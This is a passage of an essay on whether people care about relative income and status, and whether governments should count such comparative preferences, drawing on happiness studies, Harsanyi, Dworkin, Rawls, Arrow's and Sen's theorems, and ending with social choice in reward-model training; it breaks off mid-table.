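In the earlier formula *u* = *x* − *a* · *m*, the weight *a* measures how much people care about the group's mean income. Happiness studies usually use the logarithms of a person's own income and the group's mean, so that a 10 per cent rise counts the same for rich and poor. The weight is then the effect of other people's income divided by the effect of one's own. At a weight of 1, an equal percentage rise for everyone leaves satisfaction unchanged.

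Luttmer's results give three different weights. The first two columns of numbers show how many points happiness changes on the seven-point scale when income is multiplied by about 2.7 (a rise of 1 in its logarithm).

| Analysis | Own income | Others' income | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the two incomes | +0.20 | −0.20 | 1.0 |
| Allowing for age, work, home value and other differences | +0.12 | −0.21 | 1.7 |
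| The same, with own income predicted from occupation and industry, and without home value | +0.37 | −0.28 | 0.8 |

A weight of 1.7 would mean that everyone becomes less happy when all incomes rise together. Luttmer had good reasons to distrust this figure, because people report their incomes inaccurately and the value of a person's home captures part of the effect of income. Both problems make a person's own income look less important than it is. The third analysis corrects for them, and its weight of about 0.8 is probably the most credible of the three, though the data could not rule out a weight of 1.

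If Boyce and colleagues are right that only rank matters, the result is the same as with a weight of 1, because an equal percentage rise for everyone leaves all ranks unchanged. They used this to explain the Easterlin paradox, the finding that richer people are happier than poorer people in the same country, although the country may not become happier as it grows richer. Card and colleagues, however, mention work by Stevenson and Wolfers in which absolute income mattered more than relative income. Taken literally, the Dutch lottery result implies a weight close to zero for lottery winnings.

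A government that needs a working figure could reasonably assume the weight is well above zero and probably below 1 in rich countries. The Californian experiment makes a weight of zero on colleagues' pay hard to believe, but it can't narrow the range because it did not estimate the effect of people's own income. The weight may differ between groups. In Luttmer's data, neighbours' earnings seemed to matter little to people who had never married or whose marital status had changed between the interviews, although the differences between groups could be due to chance.

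### Envy, prices, prospects and fairness

Even an exact measure of how much other people's incomes affect satisfaction would not explain why they do. In a forum debate about status, one participant wrote that they valued status only as a means, as a hungry person values a fork, but guessed that at least nine in ten of the people they met wanted it for its own sake. Others answered that most people want respect, admiration or love, and that "status" is only a collective name for these. If they are right, a government may be able to supply some of these things without changing anyone's rank.

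One possible reason is envy, in which people feel worse simply because someone else has more. Luttmer's finding about socialising fits this, but the Dutch lottery result does not fit it well, because a neighbour's new car should be as easy to envy when bought with lottery winnings as when bought with a salary.

Another possibility is that people care about rank because it affects what they can get. When neighbours earn more, they may push up house prices or take their children out of the local public schools. Rising house prices should hurt tenants more than owners, and worse schools should hurt families with children most. Luttmer found no significant difference in either case. The Californian experiment is stronger evidence against this explanation. The e-mail did not change anyone's pay or the price of anything, yet low earners became less satisfied within days because of what they had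 learned.

Other people's success can also give people hope for themselves. A junior administrator who discovers that her senior colleagues earn well may expect to earn well herself later. If this were the main effect, the e-mail should have made low earners more satisfied and high earners less satisfied, but low earners became less satisfied. Card and colleagues still did not completely rule out this explanation, because a person may expect a better future and be more annoyed with her present salary at the same time. Studies in developing countries and in countries moving from central planning to markets have given more mixed results than studies in rich countries, perhaps because people there more often see a neighbour's success as a sign that they can succeed too.

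Low earners may also have been objecting to unfairness. An employee who learns that a colleague with the same job and less experience earns $8,000 more can be angry even if she has never cared about rank. One of the three questions behind Card and colleagues' satisfaction score was whether the employee's pay was fair in relation to that of others in the department, so the score mixes fairness with satisfaction. Fairness would also explain why high earners did not react, since learning that they were well paid gave them no reason to complain, and it would explain the lottery result, because people don't think they were owed a lottery prize.

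Economists who write about relative income usually give fairness less attention than it probably deserves. A researcher could test whether it matters by giving some low earners a good reason for the pay difference, such as a colleague's longer service, and giving others no reason. If both groups became equally unhappy, they would seem to mind the rank itself. If only those without a reason became unhappy, the government's problem would be how employers set pay, which it could do something about.

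The evidence therefore does not show whether people want standing for its own sake. Purchases cannot explain the experiment's result, but an employee who learns from the salary list that she ranks lower than she thought may want the rank itself, the respect she thinks comes with it, or a raise she believes she has earned.

### Above others or not below them

Adding a third society, in which everyone earns $50,000, to the two-society question would show who wants to be above others. People who only want to avoid being below others should like it as much as the society where they earn $50,000 and others earn $25,000. People who want to be above others should prefer the society where others earn less. The researcher could then measure how strong that wish is by raising the income in the equal society to $55,000 or $60,000 and seeing who switches to it.

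Some researchers have included a third society in their surveys. The University of Vermont summed up a later survey by Solnick with the phrase "just ahead of the Joneses", which suggests that many respondents wanted to be ahead, but only slightly. Such people would be easier to govern than people who want to be far ahead, because a small difference is enough for them.

The Californian experiment suggests that people wish not to be below others. If people generally enjoyed being above others, high earners should have become happier when they learned where they stood. They may not have become happier, but some may already have known their standing, since managers often set or review other people's pay. When Card and colleagues compared faculty with other faculty across their campus instead of only in their own department, those above the median did become significantly more satisfied. Faculty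 made up only about 15 per cent of the people in the analysis, but the result shows that some people enjoy being ahead, at least of the colleagues they consider their rivals.

In the British data, people above counted for more than people below, but both counted. Boyce and colleagues gave everyone above a person a weight, η (the Greek letter eta), so that the person's perceived rank is

perceived rank = people below / (people below + η × people above)

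The best-fitting value of η was 1.75. In a group of eleven, the person in the middle has five people below and five above, so their perceived rank is 5 / (5 + 1.75 × 5), or about 0.36 instead of 0.5. In this model, people gain from having others below them but lose more from having others above. The model assumes the same η for everyone, so it can't be used to tell whether most people care mildly about being above others or a few care a great deal.

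Luttmer's results are harder to explain if people only want to avoid earning less than others. Higher local earnings reduced happiness about as much for people who earned more than their area's average as for people who earned less. The higher earners may have wanted to keep their lead. But an area of 150,000 people contains many who earn more than a moderately successful resident, and she may compare herself with them.

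None of these studies counted the people who want to be above others for its own sake. About half of the Harvard respondents would have given up half their income to live in a society where they were ahead, but that half includes those who only wanted to avoid being behind, and it leaves out people who want to be ahead but wouldn't give up that much income for it. The wish not to be below others seems to be more common, and the wish to be above them is probably real but weaker in most people who have it. If so, narrowing pay differences within a department would remove much of the low earners' dissatisfaction, and most high earners would mind losing salary more than losing some of their lead.

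## Deciding whether comparative preferences should count

A government cannot give both Anna and Bram the larger house, but it might decide that it doesn't have to. Officials already disregard some wishes. When a resident objects to a hostel for refugees, a planning council should consider the traffic, but not his dislike of foreigners. If the wish to outrank a neighbour is like that dislike, the government can ignore it when deciding what would satisfy people best, and nobody could blame it for not giving them both the larger house.

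Suppose Anna applies to extend her house from 120 to 150 square metres. The extension would take no light from Bram's garden and would not change the value of his house, but his house would then be the smaller one. It would raise Anna's satisfaction by 6 units and lower Bram's by 8. If a utilitarian council counts both, total satisfaction falls by 2 and it refuses. If it leaves out Bram's reaction, the total rises by 6 and it approves.

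### Harsanyi on ill will

*Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982) reprints an essay by the economist John Harsanyi, who wanted governments to maximise the satisfaction of people's preferences. He held that what is good or bad for a person ultimately depends on that person's own wants. That principle alone seems to protect Bram, but Harsanyi made two corrections to it. The first was to replace people's actual preferences with their "true" ones, the ones they would have if they knew the relevant facts, reasoned with great care and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. If Bram wants the larger house only because he wrongly thinks his in-laws will respect him for it, the council can ignore the wish.

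Harsanyi's other correction was necessary because a calm and well-informed person can still be malicious. His argument can be set out as follows:

1. People's moral duties to one another rest on goodwill and sympathy.
2. Goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anyone to help him hurt another out of ill will.
3. Sadism, envy, resentment and malice are forms of ill will.
4. A government should therefore leave such preferences out of the total it tries to maximise.

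Harsanyi holds that an envious person remains a member of the moral community, and that only his hostile preferences should be excluded. Bram's health and his children's schooling still count as much as anyone's.

If Bram's 8 units come from envy, the council approves Anna's extension, which seems right. Bram's own application is harder to decide. He wants 180 square metres because Anna has 150, but he bears her no ill will. His success would disappoint her only in the way that job applicants are disappointed when someone else is hired. Harsanyi did not think it wrong to want status. A decade later, his *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* listed social status alongside money, success and love among the things people want to actually have, not just believe they have.

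The council therefore has to tell ambition from ill will. It could ask what Bram would do if he had nothing to gain. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* describes money-burning games, which economists use to study how willing people are to make others worse off, even at a cost to themselves. If Bram would pay a thousand euros just to have Anna's application refused, he has the kind of preference Harsanyi wanted to exclude.

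This test has an awkward result for people who care only about rank. Someone who wants only *a* > *b* is equally happy to add 40 square metres to his own house or to see his neighbour lose 40, and he will choose whichever is cheaper. The council could count the satisfaction he gets from building and disregard any he gets from stopping his neighbour from building. That seems a fair reading of Harsanyi's argument, but the two neighbours would still be competing to have the larger house.

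Harsanyi admitted that he had no precise way to draw the line. He mentioned the German philosopher Leonard Nelson, who thought that people have to respect only the *legitimate* interests of others, but complained that Nelson gave no clear criterion for legitimacy. Harsanyi left the problem for another occasion.

### Dworkin on personal and external preferences

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued from equality instead of goodwill. Writing in The New York Review of Books in February 1976, he asked why a Texas law school could not defend segregation on the ground that most Texans after the war preferred it. His answer depended on a distinction between two kinds of preference. A *personal* preference is for one's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, and an *external* preference is for how goods or opportunities go to other people. A white applicant who favours segregation because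 it improves his own chances has a personal preference. If he favours it because he despises black people, his preference is external. The argument runs:

1. Adding up preferences is an attractive way to decide because it treats everyone as an equal.
2. If the total includes external preferences, a person's chances depend partly on how much others respect or like her.
3. A government that lets her chances depend on this does not treat her as an equal.
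4. It should therefore count only personal preferences.

Dworkin's example was a town that can afford a swimming pool or a theatre, but not both. Suppose 40 residents want to swim, 50 want to see plays, and 20 would do neither but prefer the pool because they admire athletes. If they all care equally strongly, the pool wins by 60 to 50. Dworkin called this a form of double counting, because the swimmers benefit from their own preferences and again from the admirers' preference that swimmers get what they want. If the town counts only personal preferences, the theatre wins by 50 to 40. The admirers mean well, so Dworkin's rule excludes some kindness as well as malice, whereas Harsanyi's rule excludes malice but not kindness.

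The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that nobody's preference counts twice here. He argued that the admirers are 20 additional people, and that a town that ignores them fails to treat *them* as equals. Dworkin (1981), in *Is There a Right to Pornography?*, replied that this would be a good objection if preferences were votes, because someone who gives his only vote to the swimmers has none left for himself. But someone who reports an extra preference to a utilitarian government keeps the full weight of his other preferences.

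Dworkin also said that "double counting" only summarised his argument, and he gave a fuller version. In his example, many people in a town love a woman called Sarah and want her preferences to count twice. Almost everyone would reject a constitution that gave her preferences double weight. Yet a government that counts everyone's preferences equally, including those of Sarah's admirers, will favour her in much the same way. A Nazi's wish that Jews should have less raises the same problem. The government adds up preferences because it believes that everyone's count equally, so it cannot consistently try to satisfy the wish that some people's should count for less.

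A utilitarian could answer that the government doesn't have to agree with Sarah's admirers to notice that they are disappointed. Dworkin thought this answer failed because a government committed to giving everyone's preferences equal weight has a duty to defeat the opposite theory. He argued that it cannot also have a duty to satisfy that theory's supporters as energetically as it satisfies everyone else.

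Bram's objection to Anna's extension is about what somebody else gets, so it is external by definition and the council should ignore it. But Dworkin's reasons for the rule fit Bram badly. Bram doesn't despise Anna or think her preferences should count for less than other people's, and he would object just as much if a bishop lived next door. He also doesn't hold a theory of justice that contradicts the council's. The argument for ignoring his objection is much stronger if he comes from an old village family and thinks newcomers like Anna should not live in bigger houses than his, because his objection then depends on a belief about who deserves less.

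It is also unclear whether Bram's wish for the larger house is personal or external. He would enjoy the house himself, but partly because Anna's is smaller. Dworkin recognised that the two kinds of preference can be hard to separate. A white student's preference for white classmates is about his own company, but it usually depends on contempt for others. Dworkin thought that where prejudice is widespread, any argument that relies on such preferences to disadvantage the minority is unfair.

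He was less strict about people who do not want to see pornography on display in the street. They may disapprove morally of their neighbours, but they may also have a legitimate concern for their own lives. Ignoring them altogether would be unfair too, so he allowed restrictions that do not seriously harm the people restricted. By that rule, the council might ask Anna to put her new windows on the other side, but it could not refuse the extension to please Bram.

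Michael Winger, a New York lawyer, raised another difficulty in a letter to the magazine. He said that arguments for welfare programmes or charity must depend on external preferences, since they are about what other people should get. Dworkin's 1981 article contains an answer, although he was replying to Hart. Citizens may campaign and vote for whatever they think just, but the number of people who want a reform does not make it just. The surgeon who thinks hospitals underpay nurses cannot have the government count her wish, but she can still argue that the pay is unfair, and her argument is just as good if nobody else agrees.

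### Distress that remains after the decision

Bram loses 8 units of satisfaction whether or not the council counts them. In the Californian experiment, low-paid employees became less satisfied within days of hearing about a list of salaries. A government that ignored this would have to record them as no worse off. Harsanyi noted that the utilitarian philosopher J. J. C. Smart disagreed with him about excluding antisocial preferences. Smart thought pleasure was good whatever its source, and malice was bad because of the harm it caused.

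The economist Ng, discussing Harsanyi's work, argued that a government should ignore people's concern for others' welfare, whether kind or malicious, unless it affects their own feelings. By this rule, the council should ignore Bram's wish for Anna's house to be smaller unless he is unhappy about it. If he lies awake over it, the council should count his lost sleep because it is part of his own welfare.

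Ng's rule counts real suffering, but it would make the council refuse Anna's extension, since Bram loses 8 and she gains only 6. If two neighbours had the same wish, the rule would also give more influence to the one who got more upset, so both would have a reason to get upset.

Sen and Williams give an example that suggests a compromise. Mr A does not want to read a certain book, and he wants even more for Ms B not to read it. His stronger wish is not necessarily the more important one, because each person's reading is up to them. By the same reasoning, the council can accept that Bram loses 8 units without giving that loss full weight in a decision about Anna's house. If it counts his distress at half weight, the total is 6 − 4 = +2 and she may build. Nobody has a good way to decide that the weight should be a half rather than, say, a tenth.

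Sen and Williams also note that the economist James Mirrlees was prepared to ignore some effects of this kind when A "could just decide not to be unhappy" about what B reads. That seems reasonable for a passing irritation, but most people who are miserable about their standing would presumably have stopped already if they could.

A government can also take distress into account without granting the wish behind it. For example, a town can pay for therapy for a resident who is terrified of dogs and still let her neighbours keep their dogs.

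### Envy and justified grievance

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls distinguished envy from resentment. Envious people are hostile to others' greater advantages even when they lose nothing because of them, and would give up something themselves to see the others lose those advantages. Resentful people think that others have more because of an injustice, and they should be able to say what the injustice is. Harsanyi excluded both feelings. If Rawls is right, Harsanyi excluded too much, because a nurse who resents earning less than a colleague for the same work is making a claim that may be true.

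It can be hard to tell envy from a grievance, because either may lead someone to complain that another person has more. People who have more also benefit if officials dismiss every complaint as envy. The landlord who makes his tenant use the back door will probably say that the tenant is jealous of his house. Officials therefore have to hear a complaint and find out whether anyone has treated the person unfairly before they can exclude it as envious, which makes excluding envy much less convenient.

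Rawls imagined people choosing basic principles of justice without knowing their own place in society, and he assumed they felt no envy because he did not want it to influence their choice. He then asked whether a society based on those principles would cause so much envy that it became unstable. He thought some envy is *excusable*, because inequality can damage people's self-respect so badly that nobody could reasonably expect them to feel otherwise. Such envy is more likely when the differences are large and visible and the people at the bottom see no constructive way to improve their position.

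A difference of 30 square metres between two comfortable houses would hardly excuse Bram's envy. Envy might be easier to excuse in a family living in a shack beside a walled estate with a golf course. Even if the estate's owners have done nothing wrong and the family has no right to their money, the government would still have a reason to reduce the gap or make it matter less. The philosopher Robert Nozick doubted that this would help, because he thought people would find something else to compare.

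### When levelling down helps someone

*Levelling down* means making better-off people worse off without directly giving anything to anyone else. *Levelling-Down Objection and the Additive Measure of the Badness of Inequality* illustrates it with two people whose levels of well-being are 2 and 1. If the first person falls to 1, they are equal, but neither is better off. In *Giving Up Levelling Down*, Brown (2003) explains that this is a problem for egalitarians who think equality is good in itself, because they must find some value even in equality that a government achieves only by making people worse off.

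Positional goods complicate the objection. Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift argued in their 2006 article that levelling down such goods can benefit the worse-off. According to the abstract in Crooked Timber's *More on Positional Goods* (2004), levelling down may improve some people's absolute position with respect to *other* goods, and perhaps their position overall.

Suppose Anna's daughter and Bram's son are competing for one job, and each has a chance equal to their share of all the tutoring the two have received. Anna's daughter has had 30 hours and Bram's son has had 10, so their chances are 75 and 25 per cent. If the government had limited tutoring to 10 hours each, both would have had a 50 per cent chance. Bram's son would have doubled his chance of the job without receiving any more tutoring.

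*Priority and Position* points out that this argument for equality does not assume equality is valuable. A prioritarian, who gives extra weight to the worse-off, can support the limit because it raises Bram's son's chance by 25 percentage points and lowers that of Anna's daughter, who started with the better chance, by the same amount. Brighouse and Swift also thought that fair competition might justify levelling down. A limit on tutoring could be right because it makes the contest fairer, whoever gets the job.

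Brighouse and Swift acknowledged the important difficulty that many goods also have value that does not depend on what others have. If the job is in surgery and the tutoring teaches anatomy, the limit could produce worse surgeons, so Bram's son might be more likely to get the job but less likely to survive an operation. Unequal education can therefore leave someone worse off in the competition for jobs but better off overall.

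Tyssedal rejects Brighouse and Swift's claim about levelling down and thinks Hirsch's concept of goods in fixed supply makes it easy to see why. Keeping the fixed supply in mind does help. There is only one job with or without the limit, so Bram's son can gain a chance only if Anna's daughter loses one. If the government burned down the only beach house, nobody else would get to live by the sea. Levelling down can help people get a scarce good when it removes someone else's advantage in competing for it, such as extra tutoring or money, but not when it destroys the good.

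A limit that protects job chances is easier to defend than a limit on house size, because Bram's son can gain from it without caring about rank. Suppose the council instead makes Anna demolish an extension she has already built, so that both houses measure 120 square metres. Bram benefits if his wish not to have the smaller house counts, but if the council has excluded that wish, it has made Anna worse off for nobody's benefit. Whether levelling down helps anyone can therefore depend on which preferences the government has decided to count.

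### Whether counting such wishes rewards pettiness

Some critics would exclude these wishes as petty. Kevin Corcoran, writing on Econlib in 2023, discussed a version of the two-society survey in which other people earn $250,000 in the richer society. Choosing the poorer society halves a person's own income and cuts everyone else's to a tenth. Corcoran called this "pettiness to an extreme degree". He added that such feelings may have evolved, but that this is no reason to build institutions that reinforce them. *Positional Goods and Social Equality* (2023) reports that some critics of equality in general similarly think it involves an inappropriate kind of envy.

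A reader replied to Corcoran that most people object to how the rich got ahead rather than to their being ahead, and that few complain about a star athlete's income. Corcoran answered that the survey included no question about this. He was right, but it also included no question about why people chose as they did, and some of the possible reasons are not petty.

Pettiness is also a weak reason for a government to ignore a preference. Dworkin, who wanted to exclude external preferences, thought that a government that gives some preferences less weight because they are ignoble no longer treats people as equals. It should give a taste for push-pin, a children's game, the same weight as an equally strong taste for poetry. The council does not ask whether Anna wants her extra room for a library or a model railway. It needs a better reason to exclude Bram's wish than small-mindedness, such as the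 harm that granting it would do to Anna.

A more practical worry is that counting comparative preferences rewards people for voicing them. If Bram can stop Anna's extension by complaining that it makes him feel inferior, he and others will complain more often, and some may even come to care more about their neighbours' houses. This is a good reason not to let people veto what others build, but a weaker reason to ignore comparison in every policy. Economists' conclusions about the best taxes depend on whether they assume the government disregards comparison.

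### Whether exclusion defines the problem away

In the forum debate about friendly AI, some participants said that such an AI would not act on separate wishes for status. Another suspected them of avoiding the problem by treating values that people cannot all satisfy together as if they were not values. He asked why wanting high status was more of a mere "wish" than wanting an ice cream. The reply was that there was no difference, because nobody could order an ice cream from the AI either. The AI would act on people's morality as a whole, and it only had to improve on the present situation.

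The complaint is justified if a government excludes a wish *because* it cannot satisfy everyone who has it. Any government could then claim complete success by excluding the wishes it failed to satisfy. Two people who want the last seat on a flight both want something reasonable, even though one of them will be disappointed.

Harsanyi and Dworkin did not argue this way. Their rules also exclude wishes that a government could easily satisfy. A sadist with a victim at hand can get what he wants, and a town can give Sarah's preferences double weight. And the rules keep many conflicting wishes, including those of the two passengers. So one can test any proposed exclusion by asking whether the government would still make it if the wish were easy to grant.

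Excluding comparative preferences does not make anyone more satisfied, even when the exclusion is well justified. It can help a government leave nobody with a justified complaint. But if satisfying everyone means meeting every preference, the government still fails, because Bram does not have the larger house he wants.

The table applies Harsanyi's and Dworkin's rules to the five wishes that might be behind Bram's application. Neither worked through this list, so the entries show what their arguments imply.

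| The wish | Harsanyi: leave out ill will | Dworkin: leave out external preferences |
|---|---|---|
| To be above others | Stays if the person wants to rise, goes if he wants others to fall | Goes if it rests on a belief that others deserve less, otherwise unclear |
| Not to be below others | Stays unless it is envy | Same as above |
| To be treated as an equal | Stays | Stays, and equal treatment is the reason for the rule |
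| To see a fair distribution | Stays if it comes from goodwill, but his list also excludes resentment | Goes as a preference, but people can still argue for it as a matter of justice |
| Rank for what it brings | Stays | Stays if what it brings is for the person's own use |

Dworkin's rule is hardest to apply to a person who wants to be first but has no contempt for the people behind her, such as a chess player who wants to be world champion. She wants every other player to rank below her, so part of her preference is about other people, but she may respect them and would get no pleasure from their illness or bad luck. It would be strange for a government to treat this ambition like a racist's wish about who gets medicine. If the government counts her ambition, it also has to count her rivals', and only one of them can be champion at a time.

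## Combining comparative preferences into one decision

A government that counts comparative preferences still has to decide what to do when they conflict. An *aggregation rule* is a procedure that turns many people's preferences into one decision, such as adding up satisfaction or taking a majority vote. Different rules can give different decisions for the same preferences and options.

### Three people and two policies

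Suppose a government can choose between two policies for Anna, Bram and Carla. Under the equal policy, each earns 20 thousand euros. Under the unequal policy, Anna earns 25 thousand, Bram 35 thousand and Carla 60 thousand. Satisfaction is again a person's income minus a weighted mean, *u* = *x* − *a* · *m*, but the weight of comparison, *a*, now differs from person to person. Anna's is 0.9, Bram's is 0.5 and Carla's is 0, so Carla does not care what the others earn.

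Under the equal policy, the mean is 20 thousand, so Anna's satisfaction is 20 − 0.9 × 20 = 2. Under the unequal policy, the mean is 40 thousand, so her satisfaction is 25 − 0.9 × 40 = −11.

| Policy | Anna (*a* = 0.9) | Bram (*a* = 0.5) | Carla (*a* = 0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal: 20, 20, 20 | 2 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| Unequal: 25, 35, 60 | −11 | 15 | 60 | 64 |

A government that maximizes total satisfaction picks the unequal policy, by 64 to 32. A majority vote also picks it, because Bram and Carla both prefer it. A government that makes the worst-off person as well off as possible, a rule usually associated with Rawls, picks the equal policy. Anna is the worst-off under both policies, and her satisfaction is 2 under the equal policy and −11 under the unequal one.

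All three people earn more under the unequal policy, so a government that ignores comparisons will conclude that everyone gains, although Anna loses 13 points. Many people would share her objection for reasons of fairness. In a 2001 questionnaire study by Konow, up to 80 per cent of respondents thought it unfair to increase two people's resources by different amounts, though the share was much lower when he worded the question differently. In an earlier study by Schokkaert, about 60 per cent thought it fair to give more to only one person, even if this increased inequality.

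The rules also agree if the same incomes go to different people. Suppose Anna earns the 60 thousand and Carla the 25. Anna's satisfaction is then 60 − 36 = 24, Bram's is still 15 and Carla's is 25. All three prefer this to the equal policy, so it wins under every rule. The total is still 64, because swapping incomes never changes it in this formula. A government that looks only at the total cannot distinguish a policy that everyone prefers to equality from one that makes Anna miserable. But it would be strange to pay Anna more than twice as much as Carla because Anna minds other people's incomes and Carla doesn't.

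Harsanyi's 1955 theorem is the best-known argument for adding up people's satisfaction. He showed that if society's preferences meet the standard conditions for rational choice under risk, and society is indifferent between two options whenever every member is, then society must rank options by a weighted sum of its members' satisfaction. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) uses this theorem to justify the sums in its analysis of AI. The theorem does not determine the weights, and they can change the decision. If Anna counts four times as much as each of the others, the equal policy wins by 38 to 31.

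A government could also compromise between maximising total satisfaction and protecting the worst-off. Wojtowicz and colleagues derive rules that maximise total satisfaction subject to a limit on how much any person may be harmed, and they treat protection of the worst-off as a special case. The government still has to choose the limit. Anna loses 13 points under the unequal policy compared with the equal one, so a limit of 10 points rules out the unequal policy and a limit of 15 allows it.

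Their mathematics assumes that a person's satisfaction is a weighted sum of features of the outcome. Comparative preferences like Anna's fit this assumption. Her formula gives her own income a weight of 0.7 and each of the other two incomes −0.3. Representing a wish to rank first would require another feature that records who ranks first.

### Arrow's theorem

Majority voting can also fail to produce a winner. The Marquis de Condorcet noticed in 1785 that one majority may prefer A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A, even though each voter's own ranking is consistent. People who care only about their own rank easily produce such cycles.

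Suppose Anna, Bram and Carla hold the first, second and third places in a club. Somebody proposes moving Anna to the bottom. Bram and Carla would each rise one place, so they vote for it and win two to one. Bram is now first, and Carla and Anna can vote to move him to the bottom. After a third vote moves Carla to the bottom, the order is the same as at the start. In a club of a thousand members, each of these votes would pass by 999 to 1, and after a thousand votes everybody would be back in their original place.

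The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that the difficulty is not peculiar to majority voting. With three or more options, no rule for turning individual rankings into a social ranking can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for any rankings that people may have.
- It produces a complete ranking without cycles.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, society ranks that option higher.
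- Society's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person always gets his or her way regardless of what the others want.

Arrow's theorem covers rules based only on each person's ranking of the options. If a government also knows how satisfied people are, and can compare one person's satisfaction with another's, it can make reasonable decisions by adding up satisfaction or helping the worst-off without contradicting the theorem.

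But it then relies on information that may not exist. Suppose officials have measured Carla's satisfaction on too generous a scale and should divide her numbers by ten. She then has 2 under the equal policy and 6 under the unequal one, and the totals for all three people become 14 and 10, so a government that maximizes total satisfaction should choose equality after all. Or suppose Anna is naturally cheerful and officials should add 30 to both her numbers. She then has 32 under the equal policy and 19 under the unequal one. Bram becomes the worst-off person under both, with 10 and 15, so a government that helps the worst-off should choose inequality. Neither correction would change what Anna or Carla chooses, so the government could not discover the error by watching how they behave.

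The theorem also applies to preferences that are not about standing. For example, the preferences of three villages that disagree about where to build a bridge can form a cycle. Comparative preferences do not always cause trouble, because club members who want only to be below nobody can all agree on a club without ranks.

### Two houses and Sen's liberal paradox

Governments usually leave some decisions to the person they concern most. In 1970, Amartya Sen proved that this principle can conflict with respecting unanimous preferences, a result known as the *liberal paradox*. If at least two people each get the final say on one private matter, and society's ranking must also follow any preference everyone shares, some combinations of preferences will put that ranking in a cycle.

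For example, suppose Anna and Bram are each free to build a small house or a big one. Building a big house reduces its owner's satisfaction by 4 units, even after counting its value as a place to live. Having the larger house adds 6 units, and having the smaller one subtracts 6. If only Anna builds big, she gets 6 − 4 = 2 and Bram gets −6. If both build big, neither has the larger house, so each gets −4. The table lists Anna's satisfaction first and Bram's second.

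| | Bram builds small | Bram builds big |
|---|---|---|
| Anna builds small | 0, 0 | −6, 2 |
| Anna builds big | 2, −6 | −4, −4 |

The cycle appears in three steps:

1. Suppose Bram builds big. Anna prefers building big too, because −4 is better than −6. It is her house, so society should rank "both big" above "only Bram big".
2. Suppose Anna builds small. Bram prefers building big, because 2 is better than 0. It is his house, so society should rank "only Bram big" above "both small".
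3. Both of them prefer "both small" to "both big", because 0 is better than −4. Society should therefore rank "both small" above "both big".

Together, these steps put "both big" above "only Bram big", "only Bram big" above "both small", and "both small" above "both big", which no ranking can do. If the council respects both neighbours' right to choose, the neighbours build two big houses and both end up worse off than with two small ones. To prevent this, the council has to interfere with at least one person's decision about their own house.

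The clash depends on how much they care about standing. Let *c* be the net cost of a big house and *s* the satisfaction a person gains by being ahead or loses by being behind. If *s* is greater than *c*, each neighbour does better by building big, whatever the other does. If *c* is greater than zero, both prefer two small houses to two big ones. So they clash whenever *c* lies between zero and *s*. If they cared less about standing, so that *s* were 3, neither would build. If a big house were worth its price as a place to live, two big houses would suit them both.

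Sen's result still allows Anna and Bram to end up with small houses. They could sign a contract to build small, and each would be using their right to choose by signing. This works if they trust each other or a court will enforce the contract. It is harder for ten thousand households, because each would like the others to sign while it builds big. A tax on big houses could also change what each household prefers to build. Sen showed only that no rule can guarantee both freedom and respect for unanimous preferences under every possible set of preferences, not that the two always conflict.

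Excluding comparative preferences would remove the clash only from the calculation, because Anna and Bram would still build big if they were free to.

### Fair rankings without a common scale

Economists who study fair division have shown how to avoid the impossibility result in Arrow's theorem without comparing Anna's units of satisfaction with Carla's. In *Fair social orderings*, Fleurbaey and Maniquet (2007) rank distributions of goods using only people's preferences, including the shape of their indifference curves, each of which joins the combinations of goods that a person finds equally good. This means giving up Arrow's condition that society's ranking of two options may depend only on how people rank those two, because a person's indifference curve includes other options as well.

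*Welfare Egalitarianism with Other-Regarding Preferences* (Treibich, 2014) applies the approach to people who care what others have. Treibich defines a person's *egalitarian equivalent* as the amount that, if everyone had it, the person would find exactly as good as the present distribution. Under the unequal policy, Bram earns 35 thousand euros and has a satisfaction of 15. He would be just as satisfied if everyone earned 30 thousand, so that is his egalitarian equivalent. Carla's is 60 thousand. Treibich describes the rules that give full priority to the person with the lowest egalitarian equivalent.

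This differs from helping the person with the lowest satisfaction. Suppose the government has 60 thousand euros to divide among the three. To raise the lowest satisfaction as far as possible, it has to give Anna about 28.7 thousand, Bram 20.7 thousand and Carla 10.7 thousand, which leaves each with a satisfaction of about 10.7. Carla would get only slightly more than half of an equal share because other people's incomes don't bother her. Under Treibich's approach, an equal split gives each person an egalitarian equivalent of 20 thousand, so nobody has a claim to more because of how they feel about the others.

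Anna still has a lot of power under this approach when the total can change. Her satisfaction is −11 under the unequal policy and would be 0 if all three people had no income, so she would prefer that they all have nothing. No equal income is low enough to be her egalitarian equivalent, and a government that gives her full priority must reject the policy however much Bram and Carla gain from it. This is a serious objection to the approach when only one person in a million has preferences like Anna's.

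A government may be able to avoid asking people about such feelings. When it divides several goods, it can try to equalise what people have, and consider their feelings about others only when checking whether a change would benefit everyone. Some rules that meet both aims then give the same ranking whatever people feel about each other's goods. If the government wants to equalise something other than resources, it has to learn about those feelings. These results leave out altruists, and they require that additional goods can always be shared out so that everybody gains. Anna, Bram and Carla meet this condition. If their total income rises by 30 thousand euros, the mean rises by 10 thousand, so Anna needs a raise of more than 9 thousand, Bram needs more than 5 thousand and Carla needs anything above zero. The 30 thousand is enough, because these raises need to total only slightly more than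 14 thousand.

### Social choice in AI alignment

*Social choice theory* is the study of such rules, and AI researchers have begun to use it because they face a similar problem. Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer, and the developers use these marks to train a *reward model*, which scores any answer. They then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. If the people disagree, the reward model has to combine their preferences, even if the developers never thought of this as a vote.

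*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on the rule implicit in this procedure. Under ideal conditions, with unlimited comparisons and a separate score for each answer, the standard method ranks answers by *Borda count*. An answer's Borda score is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. The method favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate.

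Borda counts depend on which alternatives are available. If the only choices are the equal and unequal policies, the unequal one wins because two of the three people prefer it. Now suppose an official adds two near-copies of the equal policy, one in which everyone earns 19.9 thousand euros and one in which everyone earns 19.8 thousand. Each person gives 3 points to their favourite, then 2, 1 and 0 to the others in order.

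| Policy | Anna | Bram | Carla | Total |
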